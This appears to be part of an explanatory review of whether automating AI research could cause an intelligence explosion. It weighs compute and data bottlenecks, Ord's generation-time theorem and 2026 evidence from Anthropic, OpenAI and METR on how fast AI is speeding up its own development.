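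Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research. They first worked out what an explosion would require if AI could do everything a human researcher does and the company had a fixed stock of computers. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies: r must be above 1. If σ is below 1, extra AI labour soon stops helping, and growth can explode only if each discovery makes the next one easier. They think this is implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

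The borderline case, where σ is exactly 1, is also demanding, because r multiplied by the weight of labour has to be above 1. If labour has a weight of one third, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI, r has to be above 3.

Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and they looked at how the companies responded. They did this in two ways:

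- The first version counts raw computing power. When labour became 1% more expensive relative to compute, companies used about 2.6% more research compute per employee. This puts σ at 2.58, so compute and labour are substitutes.
- The second version assumes that experiments have to grow with the models, because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. It counts the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Compute became cheaper, but the models grew so quickly that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that they could not easily use people instead. This version puts σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the top row of the table.

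The first version allows an explosion and the second nearly rules it out. One reason to prefer the second is that taking the size of the models into account completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right measure.

The data for the second version are weaker, however. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments use nine times as much compute as final training runs, though the two figures may count different things as research. An error of the same factor every year would not affect σ, but a change in the true ratio over time would. The assumption also fixes the number of large experiments each company could run, so Whitfill and Wu accept that the second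 estimate could be badly wrong.

The first estimate has problems too. It uses only 27 observations, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. The result is similar for DeepMind alone, where the wage data are best. But when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold. All of the data also come from years when staff and computers both grew, so even an accurate σ for those years might not hold for a company with a thousand times as much labour and no more computers.

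Better algorithms alone do not remove the limit in the second version. Suppose a company has enough research compute for ten experiments the size of its largest training run, and then finds an algorithm that halves the compute needed to reach any given level of ability. Each of the old experiments now needs half as much compute. But the company also uses the algorithm to train a better model on the same computers, and its new experiments have to be as large as that model's training run, so it can still run only ten.

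### Smaller and cheaper experiments

Researchers may not need to test every idea on a full-size model. If tests on a model one thousandth as large reliably predict the results, the company in the example can run 10,000 experiments instead of ten. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, and that further research might improve the predictions.

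A thousandfold gain of this kind would speed research up greatly but would not remove the ceiling, because 10,000 is also a fixed number. Whitfill and Wu's condition for an explosion is the same whether the tests are a tenth or a thousandth of full size. To escape the ceiling, AI systems would have to keep getting better at extrapolation, so that smaller and smaller tests were enough for larger and larger models.

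Tests on small models can also mislead. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms have made training 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models, but 2.5 times for the largest. Over five years, these gains compound to about eightfold for small models and almost a hundredfold for the largest. Someone who tested the new algorithms only on small models would have seen a fraction of their value at large scale, unless comparing several sizes revealed the trend.

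The other reply is that AI could run experiments with less computing power. It could stop failing runs early, much as AlphaEvolve's evaluator tries easy tests first, or switch to more efficient methods. Chan and colleagues add that some algorithmic progress requires no experiments at all. Unlike a general improvement in algorithms, these savings reduce the computing power needed for research without making the final model larger. They are plausible, and some are already in use, but nobody has shown that they could continue for as long as an explosion would need. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed, which seems right.

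### Running out of data

Language models learn mainly from text people have written. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of this text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even today's rate of progress beyond 2028. People can also write demonstrations for a model to copy, but they may struggle to produce useful ones for a system that is better than they are.

In mathematics and programming, developers have a model make many attempts at a problem, check the answers with a program, and train the model on the attempts that succeeded. Much of AI research suits this method, because an AI can change some code, run it and see whether the result improved. In biology, the feedback may have to come from laboratory experiments, which are slower, noisier and more expensive.

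A shortage of data is therefore more likely to make an explosion uneven than to prevent it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow kind, so AI systems could quickly get better at making AI more efficient while improving slowly at most other work. Ord similarly warns that even with unlimited computing power, it isn't clear that today's methods would produce a system that excelled in fields where no program can rate the quality of an answer.

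### Tasks that resist automation

AI will probably be better at some parts of AI research than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts". If AI can improve only one of two processes that each use half the compute in a training run, progress will speed up for a while and then stall until AI learns to improve the other.

Work that only people can do is a less rigid limit than waiting time, because people can move to it from other tasks. If AI takes over 80% of the tasks in a research project, the staff who used to do them can help with the remaining 20%, but extra staff can't make a training run finish sooner. Tadepalli gives a formula for the most research a company could do with a fixed number of people and unlimited AI labour. With his value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, the limit rises steeply as AI takes over the last few tasks,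 from about 60 times the original output when AI can do 80% of them to about 370 times at 90% and over 130,000 times at 99%. These figures are generous, because the model assumes that people can switch freely between tasks and leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

So if AI keeps learning to do new tasks, the ceiling may rise fast enough that it never stops growth. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) examines this in a model of the whole economy with two kinds of feedback loop. In the technological loop, progress in one field speeds up research in others; for example, better chips help people develop better software. In the economic loop, AI raises output, and people invest part of the extra output in more computers and more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the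 tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

In the simplest version of the model, σ is 1, so no task can hold up all the others. Its results are striking:

- Growth becomes explosive once AI does 13% of the tasks in every sector.
- Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring this about as automating one in the production of ordinary goods, because β is much lower for hardware.
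- In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years.

In the more realistic version, tasks can be bottlenecks for one another. Adding AI workers then has less and less effect, because the tasks that only people can do become the limit. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that AI can still cause explosive growth if it takes over new tasks quickly enough to offset this drag.

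They describe the result only as a statement about what is possible. Chan and colleagues note that nobody has data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow things down. The six-year figure comes from a simulation without such bottlenecks, and Davidson and colleagues say that an economy only just past the threshold might take many decades to reach the infinity. Still, their work answers the claim that a few hard-to-automate tasks must prevent an explosion, because a task can prevent one only if AI remains unable to do it for long enough.

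Including hardware also eases the shortage of compute. The world's stock of AI chips has doubled about every seven months since 2022, so Whitfill and Wu's assumption of a fixed stock of computers is realistic only over a short period. But a better chip design doesn't help until someone manufactures the chip, and Chan and colleagues note that hardware improvements usually depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years.

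### Ord's theorem on generation time

In most models of an intelligence explosion, feedback is continuous, so an AI contributes slightly more to its own improvement as soon as it gets slightly better. Ord argues that real improvement comes in discrete steps, because a better training method doesn't help AI research until somebody has trained a model with it. He compares this to the howl when a microphone picks up the loudspeaker it feeds. With 30 metres between them, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart, because sound takes that long to cross the gap.

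Ord calls the length of one turn the generation time. His argument about singular growth, in which ability reaches infinity by a finite date, runs as follows:

1. Each turn adds some amount to the AI's ability. The amount may be enormous, and may depend on the current ability in any way, but it is finite.
2. After any finite number of turns, ability is therefore still finite. To reach infinity by a certain date, the AI has to complete infinitely many turns before then.
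3. Infinitely many turns fit into a finite time only if the generation times have a finite sum. They do in Solomonoff's model, where each turn takes half as long as the one before. Turns of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly.
4. The gains must also add up to more than any fixed level. They may get smaller from one turn to the next, provided that they do not converge on a ceiling.
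5. If both conditions hold, ability passes every finite level before the date on which the turns run out. If either fails, it does not, and exceeding one condition by a wide margin cannot make up for missing the other.

Any minimum generation time therefore rules out singular growth. If a turn can never take less than an hour, an AI can complete fewer than 9,000 turns a year, and no finite gain per turn would be large enough to produce such growth. AI companies work on many improvements at once, which may make progress smoother than a series of separate steps, but Ord shows that a continuous equation with a fixed delay between an improvement and its effect cannot produce singular growth either.

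He illustrates the theorem with two imaginary AI systems. In the first, the nth turn takes 1/n units of time and multiplies ability A by 2 to the power of A. In the second, the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 units, which is slightly shorter, and adds only 1/n to ability. The second system's ability reaches infinity, but the first's never does because its turns shorten too slowly. The table shows both systems starting from an ability of 1, with a first turn of one month.

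| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 turn (1 month) | 2 | 2 |
| After 2 turns (about 1.5 months) | 8 | 2.5 |
| After 3 turns (about 1.8 months) | 2,048 | 2.8 |
| After 4 turns (about 2.1 months) | a number with 620 digits | 3.1 |
| Reaches infinity | never | after about 8 years and 5 months |

The second system's ability is only about 460 a month before it reaches infinity, so the system that never reaches infinity is the more alarming one, as with Moravec's equations. The theorem counts against the infinity in the six-year simulation, but not against very fast growth, which can happen even when every turn takes the same time.

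### How short a turn could become

Today's feedback loops differ greatly in how long each cycle takes. An AI can redesign its own scaffold, the software through which it uses tools, in seconds. Improving the main stage of a language model's training takes months, and Ord suggests that developing a successor to the most advanced machines for printing chips could take decades. The quick loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. The Darwin Gödel Machine's dependence on its language model suggests that an AI that kept redesigning its scaffold without changing its underlying model would probably soon run out of improvements.

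The most important self-improvement loop at present probably includes training a new model. Chan and colleagues say that a training run can take three months or more. If every pass through the loop included a run of that length, there could be at most four passes a year. Fitting ten years of progress into one would then require each new model to bring two and a half years' worth.

Developers can avoid some of this wait by repeatedly improving an existing model with further training, which takes less time than starting afresh. More efficient algorithms also let them reach a given level of ability sooner. But if training becomes twice as efficient, a company can have an equally good model in half the time or a better one in the same time, and competition may push it towards the better one. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either further training or more efficient algorithms can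 go.

Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times could come arbitrarily close to zero. He finds the following sequence plausible, assuming that each turn improves ability by a constant percentage:

1. People do all the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more and more of the work, so the turns get shorter. The growth rate climbs, which makes this phase super-exponential.
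3. The turns reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, but at a machine's pace.
4. Ability approaches some ceiling and levels off. The limit might come from the available data, the design of the chips, the type of algorithm or intelligence itself.

Suppose that each turn improves ability by 20%, and that automation shortens a turn from six months to two weeks. Ability then grows by 44% a year in the first phase and more than a hundredfold a year in the third, when each year brings what used to be 13 years of progress. This is an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it, even though growth is never singular. If the shortest possible turn were three months, the pace would only double, unless each turn also brought a larger gain.

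The minimum generation time is therefore one of the most useful things to know about a possible explosion, but forecasters cannot work it out from the doubling times they often quote. A loop that doubles ability in each one-month generation has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it in each two-month generation. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for the two main stages of training.

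## What AI systems doing AI research show so far

AI systems now do much of the work at the companies that build them, so there is some direct evidence on this question. For each finding, it matters whether the ability being improved is also used to make the improvement, and whether progress is speeding up. Either can be true without the other. For example, a compiler that compiles itself becomes faster only once, and progress can speed up because people had a good idea.

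### How much of the work AI does

Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits to over 80% between January 2025 and May 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, explains that this figure counts only code that goes into the company's main codebase. Anthropic's leaders have estimated that the share is 90% or more if scripts and experimental code are included.

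Anthropic also measures the share of whole pieces of research and engineering work that AI completes by itself, with only high-level supervision. This share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, doubling about once a month. That rate cannot continue for long, because two more doublings would take the share past 100%. The remaining work may also be harder to hand over.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company had an automated "research intern" by September, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, Kahn (2026) reports that OpenAI says its agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do.

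Anthropic trains its Claude models to write code, and it uses code written by Claude to build the next Claude model. This feedback loop includes only part of the work, because people still choose the goals.

### Why a share of code is not a speed-up

Suppose a company's engineers write 100 lines of code a day. If AI takes over 80 of those lines, it writes 80% of the company's code. If the engineers keep writing 100 lines and AI adds another 400, it also writes 80%, but the company now gets five times as much code. We can't tell from that percentage alone which of these has happened, or whether the extra code is useful.

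Anthropic also found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had guessed in 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value.

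Some of the extra work is useful but would never have been worth a person's time. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. Anthropic presumably would not have had an engineer spend four years on this, so counting the fixes as four years of progress would be misleading.

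Writing code is also only part of a researcher's job, and the parts that AI has not sped up soon limit how fast the whole job gets done. At Anthropic, people already struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it.

In March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 130 people on its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with it as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave little weight to an earlier survey at Anthropic, partly because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed.

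*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests running randomised trials that compare people working with and without AI. It also suggests that companies record how researchers spend their time and how spending is divided between computers and staff. These measures would show what AI has replaced, which counting lines of code cannot do.

### From faster staff to faster progress

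Experiments take computing power as well as labour, so AI progress speeds up by less than staff productivity does. Even if we knew exactly how much more productive the staff were, we would still have to work out how much faster AI was improving.

Estimates of the productivity gain needed to double overall progress vary widely. Anthropic estimated that it would take a gain about ten times as large as the one it had observed, or about 40-fold if the observed gain was fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the required gain at about fivefold, and says that a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, implies about eightfold. The table shows what each estimate implies, assuming that every doubling of staff speed has the same percentage effect on progress.

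| Estimate | Staff speed-up that doubles progress | Effect of each doubling of staff speed | Progress if staff are 4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 40 times | 14% faster | 1.3 times |
| AI Futures Project | about 8 times | 26% faster | 1.6 times |
| Redwood Research | about 5 times | 35% faster | 1.8 times |

So the same fourfold gain could mean that AI is improving 30% faster or 80% faster. The difference matters a great deal for forecasts, but none of the three estimates comes from an experiment.

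### Tests with a clear score

AI systems do best at research tasks that have a fixed goal and a quick way to measure success. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to make code that trains a small AI run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

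Speeding up code is an ability that improves AI, and AI systems have become far better at it within a year. But Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code had, and that nobody should expect the same speed-up in real training. Engineers had already optimised Gemini's training when AlphaEvolve worked on it, and AlphaEvolve cut the training time by 1%.

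Anthropic has also tried the more open-ended problem of whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. On the scale it used, 0% means the strong model ends up no better than its supervisor, and 100% means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. A team of Claude agents reached 97% after a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power.

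The agents had roughly ten times as many working hours as the two people, so the comparison is not quite fair. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. But unlike AlphaEvolve or the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents designed every experiment themselves.

The agents in this test improved other models at something other than research. The agents themselves were no better at research afterwards, so there was no feedback loop. The result is still relevant because an agent that can improve a training method by trial and error could probably raise a model's programming scores in the same way. It shows that AI can improve a model when somebody has defined what counts as an improvement.

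### Judging which research is worth doing

Choosing what to work on is harder to test, and AI does less well at it. According to Anthropic, Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals in both engineering and research. Anthropic thinks people are also still better at judging which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end.

Another of the company's tests was more encouraging. It took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether Claude or the researcher had made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

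These were moments when the researcher had chosen badly. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models made the better choice only about 20% of the time. If a researcher's day were an even mix of the two, Claude would make the better choice about 42% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% suggests that Claude's judgement is improving, though it concerns only the choice of the next step in a project, not the choice of project.

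AI models also fall short on ordinary office work. In November 2026, the research institute Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, though two of the six had the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

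Walsh's distinction between being good at tasks and being good at improving AI therefore still partly holds. The division is now within AI research, between programming and experiments, and judgement.

### A faster trend and its possible causes

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one scale. From September 2024, the best score rose by about 14 points a year. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 a year later. That 20-point gain is about 1.4 times the earlier annual rate.

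Two models are a small sample. Epoch's margin of error for Gemini 3 Pro is about 151.5 to 158.4, so the gain may have been between 16 and 22 points, even if the newer score is exactly right. That whole range is above 14, though its low end is only slightly above.

Even if progress clearly accelerated, we would not know why. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, when AI was writing almost none of the code at Anthropic. This earlier acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and with more use of reinforcement learning. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. People had found a better way to train AI, and progress accelerated without much help from AI in doing the research.

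Something similar could have happened again in 2026. The index would also rise faster if a company hired more people, bought more chips, or trained its models on tasks that resemble the tests. To find out how much AI itself contributed, one has to look at the resources used in the research as well as its results.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt to do this so far. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

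According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Other ways of analysing the data give between 1.1 and 2.9.

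When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models. The data include models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that from the public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

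METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the current acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, though it thinks other factors played a part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

Progress 1.8 times as fast would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's estimate in the table above, which implies that staff would have to be more than 20 times as productive to achieve it. Nobody claims that they are. Redwood's estimate implies that they would have to be only about four times as productive. So if METR is even roughly right, faster staff speed up progress considerably more than Anthropic estimated.

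Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, Anthropic said, it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR also found that AI could not yet by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic reported "signs of life".

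The result surprised some people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. In August, Anthropic did not think that AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). By early November, it was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling of overall progress plausibly due to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

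### Self-sustaining acceleration

Doubling the pace fits a year's progress into six months, but that is not yet an intelligence explosion, and it need not lead to a further doubling. Cunningham and colleagues proposed a more demanding test, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. AI systems pass it if they can make progress accelerate on their own, without any growth in staff, training compute or other outside inputs. Chan and colleagues consider this necessary for an explosion that comes from better software alone.

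The growth equation gives a rough idea of what the test requires. If the number of people and computers stays the same, AI's contribution to research has to grow fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. How fast it has to grow depends on r, the returns to research effort.

| Value of r | Growth in effective research labour needed per doubling of software quality |
|---|---|
| 1.89 (Ho and Whitfill, language models) | 44% |
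| 1.39 (the average used by Chan and colleagues) | 65% |
| 1.07 (Tadepalli) | 91% |

Under full automation, effective labour is assumed to double whenever software quality does, which is enough in every row. While people still do part of the work, it grows by less than that. With the middle value, effective labour would have to grow nearly fourfold every year for software quality to keep doubling every 4.5 months. Anthropic's staff reported a total gain of fourfold over working without AI, and the company thinks that figure was too high.

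This helps explain why Cunningham and colleagues, in an analysis published in July 2026, found that AI's contribution was still below the threshold. Chan and colleagues accept that conclusion but think newer systems are probably getting close. The calculation leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, and including it would make the threshold harder to reach.

METR's finding does not show that Anthropic has crossed it. METR ruled out *faster growth* in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but part of the current pace may still depend on AI companies continuing to add chips and staff, as they have so far. Nobody has seen what happens when a leading company gets better AI systems but no more computers.

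Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the feedback loop into stages and asks what the new evidence says about each:

1. Better AI provides more research labour. Davidson now thinks this stage is much stronger than he used to, because a moderate gain in ability led to a large gain in useful work.
2. More labour leads to more research overall, unless a shortage of computing power gets in the way. Progress has roughly doubled in speed without such a shortage stopping it, which rules out the most pessimistic views. But Davidson always thought it more plausible that the shortage would appear later, so he has changed his mind only a little.
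3. More research leads to better AI. This also looks somewhat stronger, since part of the recent progress came from AI simply being easier to improve than expected.

He concludes that full automation of AI research is likely to arrive much sooner than he had thought, but that an explosion afterwards is only moderately more likely. This seems right, because the evidence from 2026 is mostly about how quickly AI is taking over the research, and an explosion depends on what happens after AI has taken it over.

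### The same facts read two ways

Chan and colleagues think that the evidence, though preliminary, is consistent with a path to an explosion. They point to the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. It used to double about every seven months, and since 2024 it has doubled about every three. If that continues, AI will be able to do research projects that take several months by the middle of 2028. (The measure counts a task as within reach if AI succeeds half the time, so some of these projects would fail.)

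Others expect this sooner. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. These forecasts extend very short trends, and different kinds of growth look similar at first, as the earlier comparison of growth curves shows.

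Anthropic answers the objection that AI lacks judgement by arguing that Claude could speed up AI research even if its judgement never improved. It argues, much as Genewein and colleagues do, that most progress comes from small steps, such as making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude already does this well. People could then spend nearly all their time choosing directions, and each person could steer far more work. But the speed-up would have a limit, because once Claude had taken over the other work, it could not free up any more of people's time.

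Ord is more sceptical and doubts that small changes will be enough. Claude's weakness at choosing goals supports his view, but Anthropic's test of next steps suggests that the gap may be closing.

The recent acceleration also fits his forecast, in which growth speeds up while AI takes over the work and then settles into exponential growth at a faster rate. However, one would expect the pace to double early in both that process and the runaway growth he thinks unlikely. The two forecasts differ over what happens when little human work is left to automate, and Anthropic's 26% suggests that this point was still some way off in August.

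A company could test whether better AI models keep speeding up AI research. It could give one research team a fixed number of people and computers, supply it with each new model as it arrives, and record how quickly the team improves a particular kind of AI system. If the improvements kept coming faster, the process would be sustaining itself, at least on that team's problem. If they sped up at first and then slowed, the team would have reached a limit, and its records might show whether it was short of ideas, judgement or computing power.
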